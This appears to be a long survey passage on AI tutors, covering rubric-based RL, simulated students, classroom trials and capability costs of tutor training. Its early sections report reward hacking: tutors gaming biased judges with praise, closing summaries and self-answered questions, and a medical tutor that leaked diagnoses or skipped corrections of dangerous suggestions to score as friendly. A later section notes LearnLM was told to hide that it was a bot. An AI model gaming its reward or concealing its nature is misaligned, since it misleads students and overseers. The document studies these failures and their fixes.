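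Tio and colleagues call such replies "agreeable inaccuracies" and warn that several trained tutors produce them. They counted 40 from their own tutor, 83 from SocraticLM and 9 from TutorRL. But these counts don't show that training made the problem worse. The two untrained models made one such error each in fewer than 1,000 words, which is too little text to estimate a useful rate, and the praising tutor had the lowest rate per word of all six models.

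### What a tutor can learn to exploit in a judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. RL raises the total, and adding praise may be the easiest way to do that if the judge is biased toward praise.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with questions about medicine and science. Whenever the training judge decided that a model had started to meet a criterion, three stronger models checked the decision. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these decisions that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the model had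 met only one part. A tutor could similarly get full credit for finding a student's mistake when the criterion also requires it to help correct the mistake.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger judge in training, grader models using the medical rubric chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's for 86% of questions. Without the rubric, the same graders chose the untrained model's answers for 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, so the trained model wrote longer answers that covered more points and contained more errors.

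PEARL's rubric has some of the same weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by 46 points for metacognition but only 4 for Socratic guidance. A tutor can improve its metacognition score by adding a request for an explanation and a closing summary, whereas good guidance requires asking the right question at the right moment. But the teachers preferred PEARL to its base model, so the training did more than exploit the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite preference when they removed the rubric.

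A tutor can also easily fake a guiding question by answering it in the same message, as in "What is 80 divided by 0.8? It's 100," which leaves the student no work. For this reason, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) scores separately whether a tutor breaks a problem into steps and whether it leaves the student something to do.

In the most serious exploit, the tutor earns reward by being pleasant instead of correct. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor for groups of medical students. When early rewards emphasized reaching the right diagnosis, the tutor gave the diagnosis away. When they emphasized friendliness, it softened or skipped corrections of dangerous suggestions. The team then added a veto that gives any unsafe or factually wrong reply −15, regardless of its other scores. Without the veto, the tutor's rating for medical accuracy and safety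 fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while its rating for teaching strategy barely changed, from 8.33 to 8.30.

Eduardo's correctness gate works like this veto. In PEARL, accuracy is only one of eight equally weighted scores, so a tutor could in principle offset a false statement with warmth and good questions. The completeness check limits this by giving unfinished lessons no reward, but it doesn't detect a false statement in a lesson that still ends on the right answer.

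Developers can also make the judge harder to exploit. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that adds a new rule whenever an exploit appears during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training begins. It also describes another method, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

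The survey also suggests combining the rubric with a different kind of evidence, such as whether a program runs. For a tutor, this could be the student's result on a new problem, which praise and closing summaries are unlikely to improve. Eduardo's reward already uses such a test, but adding one to PEARL would be hard because PEARL's student is a capable model playing a weaker one. Its result would partly measure how well it played that role.

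## StudentSim: training tutors against models of individual students

Training a tutor on a simulated student depends on that student making mistakes and learning from help much as people do. TutorRL and Eduardo avoid role-play by using a small model that fails at many of the problems, but it may not fail where a twelve-year-old would, or recover for the same reasons. If real students add 20% of 80 and the simulated one misreads the question, the tutor practises correcting a mistake those students don't make.

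### How closely simulated students match real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, checked simulated students against real conversations. They used about 1,900 chats from the learning platform Eedi, in which trained tutors helped British middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics problems. At each point in 382 test conversations, a simulator read the chat so far and wrote the student's next message, which the team compared with what the student had actually written.

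The study tested several prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest was TutorRL's student prompt, lightly edited. Another, called the oracle, included a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, so the model had seen some of the answers. The study also fine-tuned small Llama models on the real students' messages, then used DPO to train them to prefer messages that scored higher on its own measures. All scores run from 0 to 1.

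| What the simulated message should match | Simple prompt | Oracle prompt | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | The same after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of message, such as an answer or a question | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Whether the student was right | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| The specific error, when the student was wrong | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Estimated change in the student's knowledge | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
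| Meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Wording | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood of the tutor's actual next reply | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning made the messages much more like a student's, but it barely helped the models reproduce students' errors. When a real student was wrong, the fine-tuned models made the same mistake less than a tenth of the time, and even the oracle did so only about a fifth of the time. The prompted models' better scores for correctness are misleading, because these models mostly gave right answers and so did most students. Three people with mathematics teaching experience assessed 190 of the student turns by hand and found much the same pattern.

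A simulator can't score perfectly, because a student could reasonably have written something else, and the highest achievable score is unknown. But some differences between simulators and real students don't depend on predicting the exact message. Real students wrote about four words per message, a GPT-4.1 simulator shown an example conversation wrote eleven, and the DPO model wrote two. When one student was asked whether they were happy to enter their answer, they typed "yes", while a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

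The fine-tuned models rarely asked questions or made typing errors, and they wrote in much the same way whichever student they were simulating, although some real students were talkative and others sounded helpless throughout. Every method also overestimated how often students would be right. A tutor trained on these simulated students would get too little practice responding to confusion and almost none adapting to individual students.

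### One simulator for each student

StudentSim, which Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois released in September 2026, tries to solve the second problem by training a separate simulator for each student. This is difficult because one student leaves very little data. In the English-writing collection used in *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), half of the learners had written three essays or fewer.

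StudentSim therefore trains each student model in two stages, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The first stage pools the records of many students in a subject, so the model learns the mistakes they share and how to revise an answer after a tutor's comment. The second stage continues training on one student's records alone.

| Subject | Source | Pooled training | Training for each individual | Individuals tested |
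|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Games on the website Lichess | 100,000 records from 100 players | 1,000 records | 30 |
| English writing | Essays by foreign learners, with teachers' corrections | 7,800 records from 200 learners | 73 records | 15 |
| Mathematics | Answers on the homework platform ASSISTments | 23,400 records from 200 students | 153 records | 15 |

Pooling records helps the simulator predict a player's moves. For three chess players, Yang and colleagues replaced the pooled records with each player's own 1,000 records, repeated 100 times to keep the amount of training the same. The simulator then predicted 46% of the player's moves, down from 51%.

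About four-fifths of the training records pair a problem with what the student did. The rest add a tutor's comment on a wrong answer and then the corrected answer. Yang and colleagues measure the two corresponding abilities separately. Behavioral fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces what a student does alone, and guidance responsiveness is how often it reaches the correct answer after a tutor's comment. A simulator can have one ability without the other. If it repeats the student's mistake even after every comment, a tutor can't learn from it which comments help. A simulator that accepts every hint may still have started from a mistake the student would never make.

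### Reproducing a student's answers

In chess, fidelity is the share of positions in which the simulator picks the move the player made. In English writing, it is how closely the simulated essays match the real ones in the number of errors of each type. In mathematics, the simulator chooses among four answers: the student's own and three that other students commonly gave.

| Subject | Comparison model | GPT-5.4, prompted with the student's history | StudentSim |
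|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.45 (Maia2, built to predict human moves) | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| English writing | 0.51 (untrained Qwen) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics | 0.49 (untrained Qwen) | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The chess result is the most convincing. In one position, three players of different styles chose three different moves, and StudentSim predicted all three. Maia2, whose only information about a player is their rating, predicted the same move for everyone, and GPT-5.4 got all three wrong. But StudentSim's description of each player includes Maia2's five most likely moves, which GPT-5.4 didn't receive, so its real achievement is the improvement from 0.45 to 0.51.

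The mathematics result is much weaker than it looks. Students answered correctly in 70.6% of the test records, so a program that always chose the right answer would score 0.71 and beat StudentSim without using any information about the students. It would be fairer to report the score on wrong answers separately, since those are the answers a tutor has to address.

### Responding to guidance

For responsiveness, the simulator reads the problem, the student's wrong answer and a tutor's comment, then answers again. The English comments come from real teachers' corrections. The chess and mathematics collections contain no tutoring, so language models wrote the comments for these in several styles, from stating the correction to asking Socratic questions.

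| Subject and style of comment | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, all styles | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Chess, correction stated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Chess, Socratic | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| English writing, all styles | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, all styles | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics, Socratic | 0.66 | 0.88 |

StudentSim is clearly better at working out the hint in a Socratic comment. But the test compares its new answer with the correct one, not with what the student did next, which the chess and mathematics collections don't record. In one chess example, a player pushed a pawn and missed a winning queen check. After some leading questions, StudentSim found the move recommended by the chess program Stockfish, while GPT-5.4 failed by choosing a different queen move, as the player might well have done too.

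A simulator with a perfect score would correct its answer after every comment, which few real students do. The training has the same limitation because the target after a comment is always the correct answer. The individual stage can therefore teach the simulator which mistakes a student tends to make, but not which explanations confuse that student. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a tutor's reward should depend on whether its guidance moved the student toward the intended answer. They leave modeling the student's actual revision to future work.

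They also report no test with poor guidance, and a simulator that improves after any comment can't teach a tutor which comments are good. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested other simulators for exactly this. They told a model to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave it one of three kinds of feedback. For the student who answered 96 francs, these might be:

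- targeted: "The shop took 20% off the original price. Did you take 20% of that?"
- misaligned: "Remember to turn the percentage into a decimal before you multiply."
- generic: "That's not correct. Try again."

A student who misunderstands what the 20% refers to should benefit mainly from the first. The Selective Flip Score measures this as

SFS = F_T − ½ × (F_M + F_G)

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. On arithmetic problems, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, switched in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases, for a score of only 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B switched in 73%, 68% and 59%, for a score of 0.09. TutorRL and Eduardo use the same model, but without the role-play.

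This is probably because any sign of a mistake prompts the model to solve the problem again using what it really knows. Do and colleagues found that stronger models could explain the student's faulty reasoning convincingly and then abandon it as soon as they received feedback. Fine-tuning on examples of students who hold on to a misconception raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on problems from Eedi. However, no students took part, so the standard itself is an assumption, and some real students do find their mistake when a teacher says only "try again".

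### From simulator to chess tutor

Yang and colleagues then used StudentSim to train a tutor. They chose chess because Stockfish can score any move, so they could measure precisely whether the student improved. The tutor was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that can read an image of the board. They first fine-tuned it on examples of chess guidance.

In each training episode, the tutor sees a position and a real player's bad move, and writes one comment. The frozen simulator reads the comment and chooses a new move. The basic reward is

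q = tanh( d / 500 )

where d is the improvement in Stockfish's evaluation, measured in hundredths of a pawn and limited to 1,500 in either direction. The function tanh flattens large values, so an improvement worth five pawns earns 0.76 and one worth ten earns 0.96. An illegal move earns −1.

This reward has the same weakness as TutorRL's without a penalty, since the tutor can simply name the best move. StudentSim follows a stated correction almost every time. The full reward therefore multiplies q by two factors between 0 and 1:

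R = q × e^(−2(1 − p)) × e^(−3b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the comment is Socratic, and b is a weighted average of the probabilities of six kinds of false statement about the board, such as naming a piece that isn't there. Two small classifiers estimate these probabilities from StudentSim's internal activity as it processes the comment. A comment that leads to a five-pawn improvement receives the full 0.76 if p is 1 and b is 0, but only 0.21 if p is 0.5 and b is 0.1.

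When a comment makes the student's move worse, the formula oddly penalizes the tutor less if the comment also misdescribes the board. This happens because multiplying a negative number by these factors brings it closer to zero.

Yang and colleagues used the pooled simulator in this experiment, rather than a model of an individual player, so that the tutor would learn to help players in general. This means nobody has yet trained a tutor on StudentSim's individual students.

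Eight competitive chess players compared the resulting tutor with two others, without knowing which was which. One was the fine-tuned tutor before RL. The other had the same RL training, but with GPT-5.4 playing the student and only q as the reward. The players completed 74 assessments covering 30 positions and rated all three tutors in each assessment.

| Tutor | Comments without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance, out of 5 | Fit to a student who prefers Socratic teaching, out of 5 |
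|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| RL with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| RL with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The three strongest players, all rated 2000 or higher, also scored the StudentSim tutor highest on every measure, but they scored its guidance only 0.14 points above that of the tutor without RL.

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the trained simulator, but the two extra factors in its reward explain much of the difference more simply. StudentSim's tutor did best on factual accuracy and Socratic style, which its reward scored directly and the GPT-5.4 reward did not. Its lead was small on general guidance quality, where a more realistic student ought to matter most. Because the GPT-5.4 reward had no factor for style, it encouraged the tutor to name the right move, which would also explain why that tutor suited a Socratic student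 less well than the tutor with no RL.

Yang and colleagues reply that the classifiers need access to a model's internal activity, which GPT-5.4 doesn't allow. But the classifiers only assess the tutor's comment, so StudentSim could have scored the comment while GPT-5.4 chose the student's move. That comparison would show how much the realistic student contributes. The experiment shows that the whole reward produced a tutor that chess players preferred, though no learner has yet used it.

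### When a simulator is good enough to train on

Researchers mostly check whether simulated students sound real. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), four education experts compared responses to the same tutor message and chose the simulated student's 41.7% of the time and the real student's 42.1%. This is weak evidence that the simulator would learn from the same explanations as a real student, and Adak and colleagues warn that a realistic-sounding simulator can still react unrealistically to a tutor's help. Chang and colleagues report that PEARL's tutor beat its base model with three different simulators. However, all three could share the same faults.

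Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that a developer should specify what a simulated learner can and can't access, and how teaching should change its behavior. That is sensible for building a simulator, but for training a tutor, the decisive test is whether the simulator matches real students on which of two replies helps more.

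Suppose a tutor can give the student who said 96 francs either a guiding question or a short explanation. The table uses invented numbers for the share of students who later solve a new discount problem.

| | After the question | After the explanation | Reply that training would favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 60% | 40% | Question |
| Simulator A | 90% | 70% | Question |
| Simulator B | 45% | 55% | Explanation |

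Simulator B is closer to the real figures in both columns, yet it would train the tutor to give the worse reply. Simulator A's scores are far too high, but an error that raises every score equally cancels out in GRPO. A simulator can therefore be wrong about how much students learn and still be useful if it ranks the replies correctly.

Testing this requires real students. A learning platform could wait until students make a particular mistake, give each of them one of the two replies at random, and set a new problem later. Even if 60% of students solved the new problem after one reply and 40% after the other, the platform would need roughly 95 students per reply for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a ten-point difference, it would need nearly 400 per reply. Testing many pairs of replies with fewer students each, then counting how often the simulator favors the reply that did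 better, would be more practical. People's predictions of the better reply could not replace this test, since the two students who ranked replies for the DPO tutor hardly agreed with each other.

The closest evidence comes from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. *ParaStudent* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models on the successive programs that 445 students submitted and the comments an AI tutor gave them. It then simulated students from another semester on new problems. A model judge checked which of the tutor's comments each real or simulated student had applied correctly.

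The best simulator was given pairs of real students, one who applied the comments more successfully than the median and one who didn't, and it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Prompted models, including GPT-5, scored 51% to 58%, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning on real revisions evidently captures something about how students use feedback that a prompt doesn't. But each pair contains different students, often working on different problems, so the simulator may partly be recognizing strong students or easy tasks, as LLMKT can. Niousha and colleagues recommend using the simulator to find comments that an instructor should review before students see them, which is much safer than training a tutor on its scores.

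RL makes the test harder to pass because it trains the tutor to produce whatever replies the simulator rates most highly, including ones no human tutor would write. A simulator that ranks ordinary replies well could still badly overrate these unusual replies. Developers would therefore need to repeat the comparison with replies from the trained tutor, and none of these projects has done so. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend that any tool built with simulated students be compared with an alternative in a study of real students before it is widely released.

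## What students learned in trials of tutors designed to guide

Trials of tutors need to measure separately how well students do with the tutor's help and how well they do later without it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani et al. in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams that they took alone. A version of GPT-4 that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. Avoiding harm is a good reason to prefer guidance, although it is a weaker result than improving learning.

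Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review from March 2026, found a similar pattern in 20 studies that could identify cause and effect. Students often did better while they had an AI tool, but the gains could weaken or disappear when they were tested without it. By November, Stanford SCALE had 52 such papers. Five of the new ones studied students in American schools, which none in the March review had done. The November update, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, considered papers published up to June 2026, so it doesn't cover two large trials from Tennessee and Maryland that came out in August and October. Meltzer (2026) reports in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* that it is still easier to show that AI saves teachers time than that it helps students learn more.

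### LearnLM in five UK schools

Google tested LearnLM in classrooms with Eedi, the platform whose chats Scarlatos and colleagues used to check simulated students. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) followed 165 students aged 13 to 15 for seven weeks. Their classes already used Eedi for about an hour a week.

Eedi divides mathematics into short units of multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then showed the same question again. A student who got it wrong again received a new question on the same topic.

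The trial randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The same students therefore had both kinds of session, so differences between students affect the comparison of LearnLM with human tutors much less than they affect the comparison of tutoring with hints.

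The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and worked in both kinds of session. In a supervised session, LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. Tutors had to revise a message until they would be happy to send it as their own.

LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the correct answer, and the misconception that Eedi associated with the mistake. In the jacket example, the prompt would tell the tutor that the student took 20% of the wrong price. It also instructed LearnLM to write short Socratic messages, ask one question at a time, and not give the answer. The trial therefore tested how well LearnLM could talk a student through a mistake that the platform had already diagnosed.

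### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. When they edited a draft, the median change was 59 characters.

Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, accounting for 44.3% of them. LearnLM often kept asking questions after the student had solved the problem and wanted to move on. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In one case, LearnLM told a student that the answer was correct and asked why, and the tutor replaced the question with an explanation of the step. The tutors were resolving the assistance dilemma themselves, and they sometimes decided to explain rather than ask. Another 33.6% of the edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the context, and 19.5%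 changed its tone.

The team found no harmful content and only five factual errors (0.1% of all drafts). One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another included a word of Chinese. The true error rate could be higher, because the team seems to have checked only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. The count would therefore miss any error that a tutor overlooked and approved. The low rate is still encouraging, but LearnLM already had the solution when it wrote these drafts.

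### What students could do afterwards

The team adjusted the results for how well each student had done before the trial.

| Result after help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on any later try in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

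Within a unit, both kinds of tutoring worked clearly better than a hint, and they differed little from each other. But students who retry the same question can repeat what the tutor said, as in TutorRL.

The first question of the next unit is a better test because students answer it without help. It is also more demanding than Eduardo's near-transfer test because the topic is new. Students did 5.5 percentage points better on this question after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor alone. The LearnLM group came close to the 69.0% achieved by students who had needed no help in the previous unit.

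The team calls this a clear advantage, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or a slight disadvantage. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, which is suggestive evidence from a small trial. The comparison used 328 LearnLM sessions and 376 human ones. A trial would need about 1,200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5.5 points.

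Two features of the analysis add to the uncertainty. It included a session only if the student started the next unit on the same day, which happened after about 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of human ones. If LearnLM's extra questions kept some slower students from starting the next unit that day, leaving them out would make its results look better. The intervals also appear to treat every session as independent, although all the tutoring sessions came from only 74 students.

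The 10.1-point advantage over written hints is more certain, with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4 points, but it may be somewhat overestimated. Students who cancelled a chat before the tutor's first message got a hint instead, and the analysis counted them with the students who received hints. If impatient or discouraged students cancelled more often, this would lower the results for hints and make tutoring look better.

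### Why the trial can't evaluate LearnLM alone

A teacher read each of LearnLM's messages before the student did and changed about a quarter of them, often when more questions would have exasperated the student. The trial therefore compares a teacher who has LearnLM's drafts with a teacher who doesn't. The advantage, if real, could come from LearnLM's questions, the teacher's corrections, or the combination. The trial had no group of students who used LearnLM without supervision, so it can't separate these possibilities.

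LearnLM may do worse without a human tutor. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that a human tutor's involvement seems to be a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. The students also had reason to think they were talking to a person. They had agreed that tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same in both kinds of session, and LearnLM's prompt gave it a human name and told it not to reveal that it was a bot. Google's arena study argued that students who know no teacher is present may be quicker to look for a shortcut.

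LearnLM's advantage may have been larger than it looked. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned new ways to question or explain from LearnLM's drafts, and tutors could have used these ideas in the sessions they taught alone.

The trial also can't show the effect of using LearnLM for months, because students switched between the two kinds of tutoring from one session to the next. The team recommends giving each student one kind of support throughout a longer study and measuring the results with an external test.

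### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

On Eedi, a wrong answer started the conversation automatically, while students usually had to start it themselves with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4, and configured it to give hints and questions instead of answers. This did not require retraining the model, so a trial of Khanmigo tests guiding behavior rather than any of the training methods.

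Oreopoulos and Low ran such a trial for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo. Students used them in the daily remedial mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes that students below grade level already attended. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

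Students practiced on Khan Academy for an average of about 30 minutes a week, but they made little use of the tutor. Of the 563 students with detailed records in the second year, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student did so on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When students did write after a mistake, the median conversation contained three student messages.

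| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that the bare answers may indicate low effort, but a number is also the expected reply when a Socratic tutor asks for the next number. A tutor like Eduardo, which relies on students writing out their reasoning, would face a harder problem, because in Tennessee only about one message in seven contained a question or any reasoning.

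Lack of access did not keep students from using Khanmigo. The software was free, the sessions were mandatory, and Khanmigo was one click away. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open by default shortly after the page loaded, but there was no detectable change in how often students used it. The company later redesigned Khanmigo to join in automatically during practice, but that change reached school districts after the trial had ended.

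The rewards used to train TutorRL, Eduardo and PEARL do not address this problem. Every training episode is a conversation, so none includes a student who ignores the tutor.

### What the Khanmigo program did for test scores

Oreopoulos and Low measured achievement with MAP, a mathematics test that the district gives every term. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. Being in a grade assigned to the program raised scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practiced more. The first-year estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two years could easily be chance. A gain of 0.08 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

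These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions, often because they had improved. Adjusting for this gives an estimated gain of 0.14 SD for a full second year of participation. The adjustment assumes that students benefit only while they attend, so the estimate is too high if they keep some of the benefit after leaving. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasizes the 0.14 SD figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* and notes that the organization had no part in designing or running the study.

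The gains can't be credited to the tutor, because the program gave students both Khanmigo and exercises matched to their latest test scores. The effect was about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo (Eames et al.) estimated 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in classrooms that used the time most efficiently. Practice alone could therefore explain the entire improvement.

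Oreopoulos and Low also compared students who had Khanmigo with one another. Those who mastered more skills per week scored higher at the end of the term. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but not when compared with students who had mastered the same number of skills. This is weaker evidence against Khanmigo than it seems, because the tutor would probably help students learn by helping them master skills, and the comparison would hide that benefit. A better reason to doubt that Khanmigo made much difference is that students used it so little.

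Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may prepare students better for MAP than for other tests. Tennessee's annual state test has no such link to the exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low will add its results when they are final.

A smaller experiment in the same district came closer to isolating the tutor's effect. Oreopoulos and Low report that they and their colleagues randomized, within one class, both access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. Help from the AI improved students' accuracy on the next question. On a short test a week later, the estimated effect was positive but small and imprecise. This experiment, too, leaves open whether the gains during practice lasted.

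The Eedi trial shows what can happen when a student who has just made a mistake is put into a conversation with a supervised tutor. In the Khanmigo trial, a guiding tutor was available, but most students didn't use it. A tutor that is excellent under Eedi's conditions could still have little effect on a school if few students use it.

### An AI assistant for college students

Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, compares two studies involving Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, one of which had apparently alarming results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in fall 2025. They randomly assigned half of the instructors to add a GPT-4o-based assistant to their courses. The assistant could draw on course materials the instructor selected.

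Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Participation in online activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29 SD, but the statistical support for this estimate was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for others.

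However, the study hardly tests guiding. The assistant had a tutor mode that led students toward an answer, but it answered directly by default. Bartanen (2026) notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that, according to the paper, only two instructors ended the term with tutor mode on. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

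Bartanen also doubts that the assistant caused the lower grades, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If it affected only those users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average to lower the overall average by 0.37 SD, which is like falling from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Access could have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors changed how they taught. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could also produce a large difference by chance. The paper gives reason not to assume that an AI assistant will help, but it provides very little evidence about a tutor that withholds answers.

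The other study in Barshay's comparison followed 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, an AI tutor that can talk aloud and draw on a shared whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. The study did not assign use at random, so the more active students may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

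Half of the students reached two problems a week on Goblins, which Barshay considers unusually good for educational software. Teachers chose the problems, and students could speak instead of typing, either of which may have helped. But the figure measures problems solved rather than requests for help from the tutor, so it doesn't show that Goblins overcame the reluctance seen with Khanmigo. Only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, roughly the average practice time in Tennessee.

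### The missing comparison with a base model

None of these trials compared a tutor-trained model with its base model among real students. Khanmigo and the Maryland assistant relied on configuration rather than training, and the Eedi trial had no group using ordinary Gemini. Even if LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage is real, it could come from Gemini's general ability, the Socratic prompt, or Eedi's information about the student's misconception. The trials can't show whether students learn more from a model Google has trained to teach than from one it has only instructed to teach.

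Eedi's platform would suit such a trial. It could randomly assign each session to LearnLM or Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model from which Google made the version of LearnLM used in the earlier trial, and give both the same prompt. Supervising tutors would correct the weaker model more often, so the students' results would understate the difference between the models. Comparing the number of corrections would help show that difference.

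The trial would also have to be much larger. If tutor training improved performance on the next unit by three points, a trial would need about 4,000 results for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The original trial had 704 for both kinds of tutoring combined. Gemini 2.0 Flash may not be a clean baseline, since Google had already added some of its tutoring data to Gemini 2.0. A fair test would need a version trained without that data, which only Google could provide.

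## What tutor training costs in problem-solving and general helpfulness

Training a model to tutor may make it worse at solving problems, and a tutor that gets a problem wrong can't help a student with it. The model may also keep asking questions when a student needs an explanation, or start tutoring people who aren't students, such as a shopper who only wants to know the original price of a jacket on sale. Researchers have measured the loss of problem-solving ability several times, but they have hardly measured the other two effects.

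### Scores before and after training

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their tutors three standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and MATH500 has 500 harder mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the change from the untrained model in parentheses.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
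| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 75.4 | 86.8 | 77.9 |
| After SFT | 66.0 (−9.4) | 79.5 (−7.3) | 79.3 (+1.4) |
| After multi-turn preference training | 76.4 (+1.0) | 87.0 (+0.2) | 78.0 (+0.1) |
| After RL with the hard penalty | 73.6 (−1.8) | 86.1 (−0.7) | 77.3 (−0.6) |
| After RL with the hard penalty and planning | 76.8 (+1.4) | 85.3 (−1.5) | 77.1 (−0.8) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 81.2 | 89.3 | 67.2 |
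| SocraticLM, trained from it | 80.4 (−0.8) | 84.4 (−4.9) | 65.1 (−2.1) |

SFT clearly weakened the model at math, which solved 47 fewer problems on MATH500, although its MMLU score rose slightly. The RL tutor solved nine fewer and the version with planning solved seven more, but both differences could easily be chance. Preference training didn't hurt performance, but it didn't reduce leakage either. The RL result is more impressive because this tutor cut its leakage from 29% to 5% and kept nearly all of its math ability.

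Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't degrade problem-solving. This is roughly right for the two RL versions in the table but wrong for the version with λ at 0.75, which they single out for its balanced performance. They tested that version on MathTutorBench, whose problem-solving task also uses GSM8K.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Problems solved | Judging student solutions (F1) | Win rate over human teachers |
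|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87% | 0.63 | 37% |
| SFT | 77% | 0.27 | 64% |
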